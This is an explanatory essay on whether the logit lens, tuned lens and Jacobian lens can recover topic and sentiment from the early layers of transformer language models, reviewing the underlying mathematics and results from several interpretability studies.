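# Can the logit lens and the Jacobian lens read topic and sentiment in a transformer's early layers?

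## What a vocabulary lens reads, and what recovering topic or sentiment means

A vocabulary lens converts the vector of numbers that a language model holds partway through its computation into a ranked list of words. The simplest version, the logit lens, dates from 2020. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds a linear correction before the conversion. Researchers use these lists to follow how a model gets from a text to its output. It is less clear that the lists show what the text is about or whether it is favourable or hostile, especially in the early layers, where the model has done little processing of the text.

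### From the residual stream to a list of words

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as two additions to that vector. An attention block brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and a feedforward block then processes the result. Both blocks add to the vector and neither replaces it:

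h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + feedforward output

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l. The residual stream is a running sum, and the model has one such vector at every token position. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

After the last layer, three operations turn the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. The final normalisation comes first and brings the vector to a standard scale. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the common variant, RMS normalisation, as

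norm(z) = Γz / r(z)

where r(z) is the root mean square of the vector's entries and Γ is a learned gain, one number per dimension. Next comes the unembedding, a fixed matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token, which produces one score (a logit) for each token. The softmax then exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

The logit lens runs those same three operations on a vector from an intermediate layer:

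logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Ferrando and colleagues gloss the result as the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the later layers. The ranked list at one layer and one position is a readout. (Implementations differ a little. The plots in the post that introduced the method, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), leave out the learned part of the normalisation.)

Let u_w be the row of W_U for token w. Before the softmax, the score of w is the inner product of Γu_w with h_l, divided by r(h_l). We call Γu_w the lens vector for w, though many papers drop Γ and use the row itself. Since r(h_l) is the same for every token, the ranking depends only on the inner product of h_l with each lens vector. GPT-2 has about thirty times more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors cannot all be at right angles. A state that gives "film" a high score will therefore usually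 give fairly high scores to some other words, whether or not they are related to the text.

For example, *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4b, an open 34-layer model from Google, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". A good continuation depends on knowing that the animal is a spider, which the prompt never states. The article plots the top eight tokens for the next-word position from layer 15 to layer 30. In the earlier layers of that range, the lens returns "been", "not" and "a", which are grammatical continuations but unrelated to spiders. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

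Layer 26 of 34 is about 76% of the way through the model, and the plot starts at 44%. For topic and sentiment, "early layers" means roughly the first third of a model's depth, which in Gemma-3-4b ends around layer 11. So the example shows how a readout works but doesn't cover the early layers.

Depth has to be given as a percentage because layer numbers are not comparable between models with different numbers of layers. Layer 20 is a third of the way through a 60-layer model and halfway through a 40-layer one. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, takes its readings two-thirds of the way through every model, at layer 40 of 60, layer 42 of 64 and layer 27 of 40. Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers and renumber them from 0 to 100. Percentages are only a rough guide, because two models may be at different stages of processing at 30% depth. Gurnee and colleagues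 report that the change from early to middle layers is more gradual in some models than in others.

### Why topic and sentiment are awkward targets

Topic and sentiment are properties of a whole passage, but a lens produces a separate readout, a list of words, for each token at each layer. A fifty-token review in a 34-layer model yields 1,700 readouts. Getting a single verdict on the review requires choosing a position and a layer, or a rule for pooling them. A person who browses all 1,700 lists will very probably find an apt word somewhere. These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so no lens can find a reviewer's disappointment at a token that comes before the first sign of it.

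A lens can also return only tokens that are in the model's vocabulary. Most vocabularies have a single token for "film" but not for "mild disappointment with a sequel". Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in a text that a model reads), which their lens shows as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", so the reader has to put them together. They add that some abstract concepts may be spread thinly over many tokens and be hard to read out.

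Even when a topic has a name, a lens may show related words instead. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of animals and applied the Jacobian lens at the commas. After "shark" alone, the readout at 79% depth already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it consisted mostly of animal words, including some that had not yet appeared in the list. Someone checking only for the word "animal" could have missed the topic, even though the other words made it clear.

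A model can use a property without the property's name appearing in a lens's readouts. Gurnee and colleagues put two different questions before the same passage. One asked for the next word, which had to continue the passage in the past tense, and the other asked when the events took place. "Past" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens with the second question but nowhere in the passage with the first, even though the predicted word respected the tense both times. By contrast, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whether the task was to name the passage's language or to continue writing in it. Sentiment could behave like either tense or language, so "negative" may not appear in the readouts for every bad review.

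### Three things a readout can show

The sentence "By the time the credits rolled, I wanted my two hours back" is about a film and is unfavourable, but it contains neither the word "film" nor any word that is negative by itself. Suppose a lens reads the residual stream at "hours".

The list might contain "hours", "hour" or "minutes", which echo the input. An echo shows that the vector still encodes the current token or closely related ones, but a dictionary could supply the same words. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist found that logit-lens readouts from GPT-2's early layers almost never looked like the input, although the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000.

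The list might instead start with "back", which would be a prediction of the next word. The model is trained to make this prediction at its final layer. "Been", "not" and "a" in the Gemma example are also provisional predictions of the next word.

Or the list might contain "movie", "boring" or "regret", which are not in the sentence and don't fit after "my two hours". Such words would be evidence that the model had inferred something about the passage, and recovering topic or sentiment means finding words like these. "Spider" in the Gemma example comes close, since the prompt never mentions the animal and "has spider" is a poor continuation.

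These cases are easy to confuse. If the sentence had opened with "By the time the film ended", attention could have copied "film" forward into a later readout. If the text had stopped at "This film was utterly", "boring" would be a sensible next word, so its presence in the readout could reflect either a judgement about the passage or a guess at how the sentence ends. Even for the original sentence, "movie" might come from an association with "credits" alone, much as the lens produced "ocean" from "shark". A convincing test therefore needs texts for which the three possibilities predict different readouts, as well as controls for echo.

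### Lexical and contextual sentiment

For sentiment, the distinction between copying and inferring has a standard test case in negation:

- The film was awful.
- The film was not awful.

Lexical sentiment is the sentiment that single words carry. The two sentences are equally negative by this measure, since both contain "awful" and "not" carries little sentiment of its own. Contextual sentiment also depends on how the words combine, which makes the first sentence strongly negative and the second mildly positive.

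The difference between lexical and contextual sentiment matters most in early layers. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of the Jacobian lens, early states are close to the input token. An early state at "awful" therefore needs almost no computation to carry lexical sentiment, because the word itself supplies it. Contextual sentiment requires attention to bring in "not" from the previous position and later computation to reverse the evaluation. A lens that returns "terrible" and "horrible" for both "awful" and "not awful" has recovered only lexical sentiment. The lens recovers contextual sentiment only if its output becomes less negative when "not" is added.

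The sentence about the credits is harder still because no single word in it expresses the sentiment. A lens that recovers sentiment from "awful" may therefore fail to recover it from this sentence.

### Scoring a set of words

Because a property may appear as a cloud of related words, checking one label is a poor measure. A word-set score uses two lists chosen in advance, one naming the property and one naming its contrast:

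word-set score = (average score of the first set) − (average score of the second set)

The scores are the lens's values before the softmax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the final full stop of the credits sentence a lens gives "great" 2.0, "wonderful" 1.1 and "enjoyable" 0.8, for an average of 1.3. It gives "boring" 2.9, "awful" 1.8 and "tedious" 1.3, for an average of 2.0. The word-set score is the positive average minus the negative average, 1.3 − 2.0 = −0.7. This score is negative even though "great" scores higher than "awful", so comparing individual words could mislead.

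The softmax denominator is the same for all tokens and cancels in the subtraction, so a score of −0.7 means that the geometric mean probability of the positive words is e^(−0.7) times that of the negative words, or about half.

However, a word-set score needs to be compared with the scores of other texts at the same layer. Some words score high in almost any text, so zero is not a neutral point. Suppose these same sets average −0.9 (another invented figure) over a large collection of unrelated sentences. The credits sentence would then be slightly more positive than usual, and the lens's reading would be wrong. For topic, the choice of contrast also matters. Scoring film words against football words will separate a film review from a match report, but that score is little help in telling whether a text is about film or theatre.

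Gurnee and colleagues use a similar but cruder measure to look for signs of deception, counting how often words like "fake", "trick" and "fraud" appear in the top ten.

The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on internal states to predict a labelled property. For sentiment, Ferrando and colleagues describe collecting the states that positive and negative sentences produce, fitting a classifier to separate them, and measuring its accuracy on unseen sentences. With RMS normalisation, a word-set score, like a linear probe, reads h_l along a single direction. The score is the inner product of h_l with that direction (the average lens vector of one set minus that of the other), divided by r(h_l). The probe gets its direction from labelled examples at the layer under study, whereas the logit lens takes its direction from the output matrix and uses it at every layer.

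Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that one direction in a model's activations captures most of sentiment across a range of tasks. That direction may not line up with the difference between "great" and "awful" in the unembedding, especially in the early layers. Probes have a different weakness, because a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information.

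### What "reliably" requires

A lens reliably recovers sentiment only if it is right on many texts that were chosen before anyone saw the readouts. On a balanced set of 100 reviews, guessing gets about 50 right, give or take 5, so 55 correct is weak evidence that a lens recovers sentiment. The layer, the position and the word sets also need to be chosen in advance, because some of the 1,700 readouts per review will be right by chance.

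A lens also has to do better than the input words alone. Counting words like "awful" and "wonderful" is a crude way to classify sentiment, but it works on many reviews without a model. If a lens only matches that baseline, it may just be picking up the sentiment of individual words. A lens could do better than word counting on texts like the negation pair and the credits sentence.

Finally, the result has to hold for other models and other prompts. Ferrando and colleagues note that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions in some models, so a success on GPT-2 may not transfer. In the tense experiment, changing only the question in front of the passage made the label appear or vanish. If "negative" appears in a lens's output only after a question about the reviewer's opinion, that doesn't show it would appear when the prompt contains only the review.

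## The case for reading early layers directly with the logit lens

The logit lens applies the output matrix to intermediate states that the model never passes to that matrix, so the results may not be meaningful. There are two main reasons to trust them. Each layer adds to a shared vector, so content written by an early layer can remain until the end. The lens also has no parameters of its own, so it cannot have learned to supply content that the model lacks. Both reasons have some experimental support, but most of it comes from the middle and later layers.

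### How early content can survive to the output

Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the final state equals the state after layer l plus everything that later layers add. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) credits this picture to nostalgebraist's post and to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), among others. It writes a token's final score as a sum, with one term for each attention or feedforward block and one for the input embedding. Let Δ_k be what layer k adds and L the last layer. With RMS normalisation included, the sum splits at layer l:

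final score of w = [Γu_w · h_l + Γu_w · (Δ_(l+1) + … + Δ_L)] / r(h_L)

Apart from the scaling factor, the logit lens at layer l keeps the first term in the brackets and drops the second. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after layer 10 of 34 the state at the end of a review has an inner product of 6 with the lens vector for "boring". If the later layers reduce this by 1, the output value is 5 and the early readout was a fair guide to it, but if they reduce it by 6, the output value is 0. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10 in this way. The early layers might also store the review's tone along a direction at right angles to the lens vector. The lens would then score "boring" at zero, even though a later layer could use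 the stored tone to produce the word.

The additive argument therefore needs a further premise, that the model keeps the same content along the same directions from layer to layer. A model could rotate its state at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then return nonsense. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect the directions to stay the same. First, a residual layer that adds nothing leaves the state as it was, so keeping the same directions is easier than learning to rotate them. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, favours many small changes over one large change. Ten layers contributing 1 each incur a total penalty of 10, while a single layer contributing 10 incurs a penalty of 100.

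These are reasons to expect that directions won't change suddenly. Both still allow a slow drift over forty layers, and the earliest states would have the most drift ahead of them.

### A lens with no training of its own

A probe or a trained lens learns its directions from data, so when it returns "negative", that output may partly reflect the data. The logit lens uses only the model's own weights. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that explaining a model with a trained lens also requires understanding the lens.

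Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, had a more specific reason to avoid a trained lens. They wanted to know whether Meta's Llama 2 models pass through English on the way to an answer in another language. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction from its intermediate states, so it would learn to turn an internal "flower" into the Chinese word that the model eventually outputs, which would hide the English stage. Similarly, a lens trained to predict the next word may miss sentiment that the model has represented but is not about to express.

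The logit lens can be biased even though it is not trained. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied it to image patches and compared the scores of "dog" and "cat". In pictures of cats with no dog in them, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on the cat's own patches until about layer 45, because the lens favoured the word "dog" whatever the picture showed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites work reporting that the lens also favours some tokens over others in text, and that it fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. If "awful" scores highly in an early layer, the cause could therefore be the same kind of bias rather than the sentiment of the text.

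### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The original 2020 demonstration used the 48-layer GPT-2 and a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The readouts converged gradually on the final prediction. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, and later ones gave words of the right part of speech or register and then better guesses, though not every position went through every phase. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", the lens returned "million" before ending on a comma (the correct word was "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's eventual first choice was usually near the top of the list. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in a 12-layer GPT-2, where the correct next token formed roughly in the middle layers.

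These results concern the next word. A different example in *interpreting GPT* is closer to the question of topic. The passage began with a sentence about people sometimes using the word "plasma" for a state of matter. After the start of the second sentence, "Other times, when people say", the model correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. At that last position, the lens ranked "plasma" low until the last layers, although the word is the subject of the passage and had occurred only a dozen words earlier. The model must have kept the information somewhere, since it eventually used it. Similarly, when a text repeated itself, the lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network. Both are single examples that nostalgebraist picked by hand, but they show that a word central to a passage can be missing from early readouts at the position where the model is about to use it.

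### Why early states look unlike their input

After a single layer, the readout was already more like the final output than like the input, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. nostalgebraist had expected the state to change gradually, so that early readouts would mostly look like the input. An addendum to the post softened this finding because KL divergence is not a true distance, and the jump was much smaller with the input as the reference point. Some tokens were also preserved better than others, such as the first "plasma" in the example above, which kept a strikingly high rank at its own position.

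Part of the explanation is that GPT-2 has tied embeddings, which means it uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. Before the first layer, the lens therefore compares the vector for "film" with a set of vectors that includes it, and returns "film" with near certainty. But the model's task is to predict the next word, and "film" seldom follows "film". The layers therefore have to add vectors that cancel or outweigh the input vector, which would otherwise push the model towards repeating the current word.

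That explains why the echo has to fade but not why it fades so early. One commenter on the post suggested that a large jump is natural because the input vector is in effect a prediction from a single word, whereas the first layer brings in hundreds of words of context. nostalgebraist also considered the possibility that the model keeps "plasma" as the kind of word that usually follows it. If so, very early readouts should look like naive guesses at the next word. Many did, but just as many were oddities such as "Garland", and nostalgebraist was not convinced.

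*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares tied models with similar untied ones, which have separate input and output matrices. The tied matrix resembled the untied models' output matrices more than their input embeddings. The paper attributes this to early training, when the output side contributes larger gradients. Scaling up the gradients from the input side reduced the bias.

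Tying therefore helps the logit lens only at the very start. In a tied model, "awful" enters the residual stream as a vector that the lens can read, and words with similar output vectors may appear alongside it, which gives lexical sentiment at most. Tying doesn't appear to make the next few layers more informative, since Lopardo and colleagues found that the early layers of tied models contribute less effectively to the residual stream. In an untied model, the architecture doesn't guarantee that the lens will return even the input word before the first layer.

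### Reading something other than the next word

The best evidence that the logit lens can find a concept, rather than a provisional next word, comes from Wendler and colleagues. In one task, they showed Llama 2 four words with their Chinese translations, then asked it to translate another word, such as the French "fleur", into Chinese. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English so that they could read the probabilities of the Chinese answer and its English equivalent at every layer. The English word "flower" is not in the prompt and is not the correct output, so it is neither an echo of the prompt nor the model's final prediction.

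In the 80-layer model, the translation task went through three phases:

| Layers | Depth | Spread of the readout (entropy) | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | up to 50% | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 51–88% | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | 89–100% | low | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits is equivalent to an even choice among about 16,000 tokens, or about half of Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary. The 32-layer and 40-layer models behaved similarly. In the translation task and a missing-word task, neither the Chinese word nor the English one received noticeable probability in the first half of the layers.

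Wendler and colleagues attribute the uninformative first half to the model still joining word pieces and building up the meaning of the current token, along directions nearly at right angles to the output vectors. To test the geometry, they measured a state's "token energy", which is how closely it aligns with the output vectors relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. In the 80-layer model, token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. So even where "flower" was easy to read, the state was only weakly aligned with the output vectors, and the researchers acknowledge that the lens doesn't show the rest of the state.

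This result is encouraging for reading topic, because a meaningful word appeared without training the lens. But it appeared at about half depth, well after the first third. "Flower" is also the meaning of the word the model is about to write, whereas a topic or sentiment belongs to the whole passage. The early readouts may still contain a weak signal, since a nearly flat distribution can rank "flower" slightly above unrelated words. Word-set scores over many prompts might detect such a difference, which a plot of probabilities would not show.

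Other researchers have also read this kind of content only in the late layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) used the logit lens to look for romanised word pieces in models that handle several scripts. It analysed only the last ten layers, where these pieces were legible, citing the risk that early readouts are poorly calibrated.

### Differences between model families

A pattern found in GPT-2 or Llama 2 may not hold in another model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) examined ten models from seven families (Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen 2). They ran the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite plausible but false answers, and used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both probabilities stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, though the details varied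 between models. In OLMo, this late jump was already present after 100 billion tokens of training.

Da Silva and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 9B, which looked very different, with a top-token probability of nearly 1.0 in the early layers. They point out that the model learned by distillation, that is, by imitating another model's outputs, but they did not establish that this caused the difference. A confident early readout is not necessarily informative, and a probability threshold that works for one model family may be useless for another. Results also differ between speech models. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), logit-lens accuracy reached 40% in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni but was zero in Kimi-Audio until layer 19.

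Positive and negative words may rise together, as right and wrong answers do. Before an evaluative adjective, a lens might raise both "great" and "awful" because either would fit grammatically. A researcher who saw only "awful" in the list would mistake the readout for a negative judgement. A word-set score would avoid this mistake because a rise common to both sets cancels out.

Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a technique meant to make answers more factual by contrasting the final prediction with a logit-lens readout from an earlier layer. On the version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question, DoLa raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Mistral 7B (32%) or OLMo 7B (25%), and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. The test concerns factual answers, and DoLa could fail for reasons unrelated to the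 lens. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that early readouts contain the same kind of information in every model.

The additive argument also depends on how strongly each block's output changes the residual stream. The same study estimated this and found that large changes continue over more layers in some models than in others. The stream seemed to settle at about the point where the predicted token rises. Before then, blocks add a lot relative to what is already in the stream, so early content is less likely to reach the output unchanged.

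### The current defence of the lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, also gives some support to the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues treat the logit lens as the special case of the Jacobian lens that makes no correction for later layers. They consider this a reasonable approximation in late layers, where residual connections keep the directions similar. They call the logit lens "quite useful in practice" and report that it captures much of the structure that the Jacobian lens finds, though somewhat less reliably, particularly in earlier layers. For inspecting a model's internal steps, they prefer it to the tuned lens, which tends to show the eventual output instead.

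Their endorsement offers only limited support for reading topic and sentiment in early layers, however, because Gurnee and colleagues describe even the Jacobian lens's readouts as noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The structure that the two lenses share is mostly in later layers.

In the early layers, finding a relevant word with the logit lens is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose that "boring" and "tedious" scored above their usual level a quarter of the way through a model, on many negative reviews that contain no evaluative words. By the additive formula, those states would already be contributing to the final scores of those words, and the effect could not come from training the lens, because the logit lens isn't trained. None of the studies above reports such a result. But a list with no such words would be only weak evidence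 that the model had not detected the reviewer's opinion, since GPT-2 predicted "plasma" after dozens of layers in which the lens ranked the word low.

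## The case that coordinates change with depth, and the tuned lens as a correction

The logit lens is reliable in early layers only if the model represents the same content along the same directions from those layers to the output. Its critics argue that the directions change with depth, so they propose translating the hidden state before decoding it. The tuned lens, introduced in 2023, learns that translation from data.

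### Basis mismatch in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose residual stream is two numbers wide and whose vocabulary contains only "good" and "bad". The output direction for "good" is (1, 0) and the one for "bad" is (0, 1). Leaving normalisation aside, the first number is therefore the score for "good" and the second is the score for "bad". After some early layer, the remaining layers together multiply the state by

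M = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

This matrix turns every vector through a right angle, taking (a, b) to (b, −a).

Suppose the early state is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "good" a score of 0 and "bad" a score of 1, so it returns "bad". The model then moves the state to (1, 0) and outputs "good". The early state contained the information, but along the direction that the output matrix uses for "bad". In a basis mismatch like this one, the model stores the same content along different directions at an early layer and at the output.

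A word-set score doesn't solve the problem. The score for "good" minus the score for "bad" is a − b at the early layer but a + b at the output. The two have the same sign only when a is larger than b in absolute value, which holds for half of all directions. Over many texts, the lens would do about as well as chance, so a reader can easily mistake a basis mismatch for missing information.

The example is consistent with layers only adding to the residual stream. The later layers add (1, −1) to the early state (0, 1), which cancels "bad" and writes "good". Multiplying the early state by M before reading it corrects the lens. This is the same as using (0, 1) as the early lens vector for "good" and (−1, 0) for "bad".

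The same numbers could also result from computation in the later layers. In "The film was not awful", the early state at "awful" might encode a negative word, and later layers might reverse the evaluation. The early readout "bad" would then be an accurate reading of the word's sentiment, and a "corrected" lens would show an evaluation that the model had not yet computed. A single text can't distinguish the two explanations, because they differ in how they apply across texts: a basis mismatch applies the same change of coordinates to every text, whereas a computation reverses the evaluation only when "not" is present.

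### Where the logit lens failed

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens can perform poorly outside GPT-2. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it returned nothing interpretable before layer 21. It also performed poorly on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, where the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. A researcher looking for topic could mistake this for evidence that the lens reads topic, since it would return "film" at the word "film" through much of the network.

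Even where the logit lens's readouts looked sensible, they favoured some tokens more than the final layer did. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, once under the lens and once at the final layer, and calculating the KL divergence between the two averages. It was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The same measure gave only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models.

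The paper's evidence that coordinates change with depth comes from covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of dimensions in the residual stream varies together. In Pythia 12B, the matrices of two layers were less alike the further apart the layers were. Two dimensions with very large variance, which appeared at layer 4, hid this pattern until they were removed. The matrices then changed smoothly with depth, though the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those before it.

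Covariance drift is expected under basis mismatch, but it does not prove it. If the early states in the two-dimensional model varied only along (0, 1), the final states would vary only along (1, 0), and the similarity measure would fall to zero. The measure would also fall if the later layers replaced the old content with new content. And if the states varied equally in all directions, the rotation would leave the covariance unchanged, so the measure would not detect it.

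Other results in the paper suggest that neighbouring layers use similar directions. Deleting any one layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first barely worsened its predictions. A translation trained for one layer also usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss. The directions therefore seem to change gradually with depth, which nostalgebraist's arguments for the logit lens did not rule out.

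### The learned translator

The tuned lens inserts an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, before the logit lens:

tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Each layer has its own translator, made up of a matrix A_l and a bias b_l. The matrix can undo a change of directions, as M does in the example. The logit lens leaves out what the later layers add, which may be far from zero on average, and the bias can supply that average.

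Belrose and colleagues train the translators to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction:

loss = average of KL(final prediction ‖ tuned lens(h_l))

The model stays frozen, and the training uses no labels for topic, sentiment or anything else. Each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Because the lens reuses the model's unembedding, training it involves far fewer parameters than training a new output matrix would. For the largest GPT-2, A_l has about 2.6 million entries, compared with 80 million in the unembedding.

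Belrose and colleagues mainly judged the lenses by perplexity, which they plotted layer by layer. Perplexity expresses uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices, so a perplexity of 20 is like an even choice among 20 tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between independently trained models. It was also much less biased towards particular tokens.

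They also checked whether the lens relied on directions that mattered to the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens's output and erased each one from the model's state. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more (rank correlation 0.89). But layer 18 is three-quarters of the way through this 24-layer model, so the test doesn't cover early layers.

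One of the paper's tests used SST-2, a standard sentiment benchmark made up of film-review sentences. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing, and the point in Pythia 12B's training at which the model's own answer had settled. The correlation between the two was 0.56 with the tuned lens and 0.29 with the logit lens, which is evidence that the tuned lens follows an answer's development more faithfully. The result doesn't show that sentiment is readable in the first third of the layers, because the lens was tracking the answer to a sentiment task and not the tone of a passage the model was reading.

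### How much of the change is rotation?

More recently, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) directly measured what each layer does to directions in the residual stream. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, they computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in the state entering the layer alters the state leaving it.

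From each Jacobian, they took the 64 input directions that the layer amplifies most and the 64 output directions in which the amplified changes emerge. "Self-alignment" is the overlap between these two sets. It is 1 if the sets span the same space, and around 0.02 if they are unrelated. The averages were:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
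| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |

"Early" here means the first five layers of the 32-layer Llama and OLMo models and the first eight of Gemma's 42, less than a fifth of the depth. In Llama and Gemma, the changes that these layers amplify most come out in almost entirely different directions from the ones they had going in. OLMo follows the same trend with depth, but its early layers change directions much less. Comparison with the untrained OLMo shows that training lowered self-alignment at every depth, most of all in the middle layers.

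The early layers are far from the pure rotation in the two-dimensional example, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe them as dominated by rotation. A pure rotation stretches every direction equally, whereas Llama's early layers stretch some directions about a million times more than others. The paper's other main measure, the Henrici departure, would be zero for a pure rotation but was 0.91 near the start of Llama. Complex eigenvalues are a sign of rotation, but they don't distinguish the early layers from later ones, because about 98% of the matrix's eigenvalues were complex at every depth.

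The late layers are more symmetric because they change the state less relative to what the residual connection passes straight through. That connection adds the identity to each layer's Jacobian. When the researchers subtracted the identity, Llama's self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at all depths, so the late layers' own computations are not especially symmetric. Their smaller relative changes are enough for the logit lens, which only needs the state's directions to be preserved. This is consistent with its better performance in late layers.

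Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives the linear effect of a small early change on the final state. In Llama, this product had an effective rank of about 7, meaning that its effect was concentrated in roughly seven of 4,096 directions. The effective rank was about 6 for Gemma and 42 for OLMo. These results support the claim that early and late directions differ. But because a rotation would lose no directions, the results also suggest that no simple change of coordinates could undo the difference.

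The study has two limits that matter for sentiment. It computed each layer's Jacobian on one token at a time, so attention had no other words to use, and the effect of "not" on "awful" could not appear. It also didn't test a vocabulary lens, so it can't show that better alignment would make "boring" readable.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) addresses that question more directly, though with much smaller models. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models of the GPT-2 small class, five of which converged, and measured the angle between what each block wrote and the model's final scores. For attention blocks, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. For feedforward blocks, it stayed near 85 degrees until the last four layers, where it fell to about 55 degrees.

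In Oskin's models, a single rotation fitted to tokens in general also carried a set of concepts from one layer to the next, accounting for 93% of the variation, which is good evidence for a shared change of coordinates. But over the layers where the prediction formed, the best rotation captured only 38% of the change, and 64% of the resulting state was new content, so the model did not reach its answer by rotating those concepts onto the output directions. On average, the final prediction became the logit lens's top prediction at layer 9.2 of 12.

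Oskin argues that the separation is useful to the model because attention averages information from different positions, and would blur their predictions together if that information lay along the output directions. Turning attention's values slightly towards the output did 64 to 84 times as much damage as an equally large random turn. The difference almost disappeared when he removed the mixing between positions.

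If larger models work in the same way, a review's tone might be stored outside the output directions in every layer, and later layers might use it to choose words without ever turning it into the word "negative". If the toy model had a third dimension that stored a favourable tone, the early state might be (0, 0, 1) and the final state (1, 0, 1), after later layers had added "good". A tuned lens could learn to translate the third number into "good", but only because the two occur together in its training texts.

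Some evidence also suggests that correcting for depth can reveal early content. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* tested both lenses on image patches of dogs and cats in a 743-billion-parameter model. The Jacobian lens, which uses average derivatives to correct for later layers, could tell the dog patches from the cat patches starting at the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. But the test used twelve images, and the patches entered through a trained adapter instead of the usual word embeddings. The same test found no comparable early signal in three smaller Qwen models.

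### What one affine map can't do

A translator applies the same map to every text, so it can correct a basis mismatch but not changes that depend on context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* states formally that even the best affine map from an early state to a later one leaves an error wherever the model's computation is nonlinear, and that this error grows with the distance between the layers. That distance is greatest for layers in the first third of the model.

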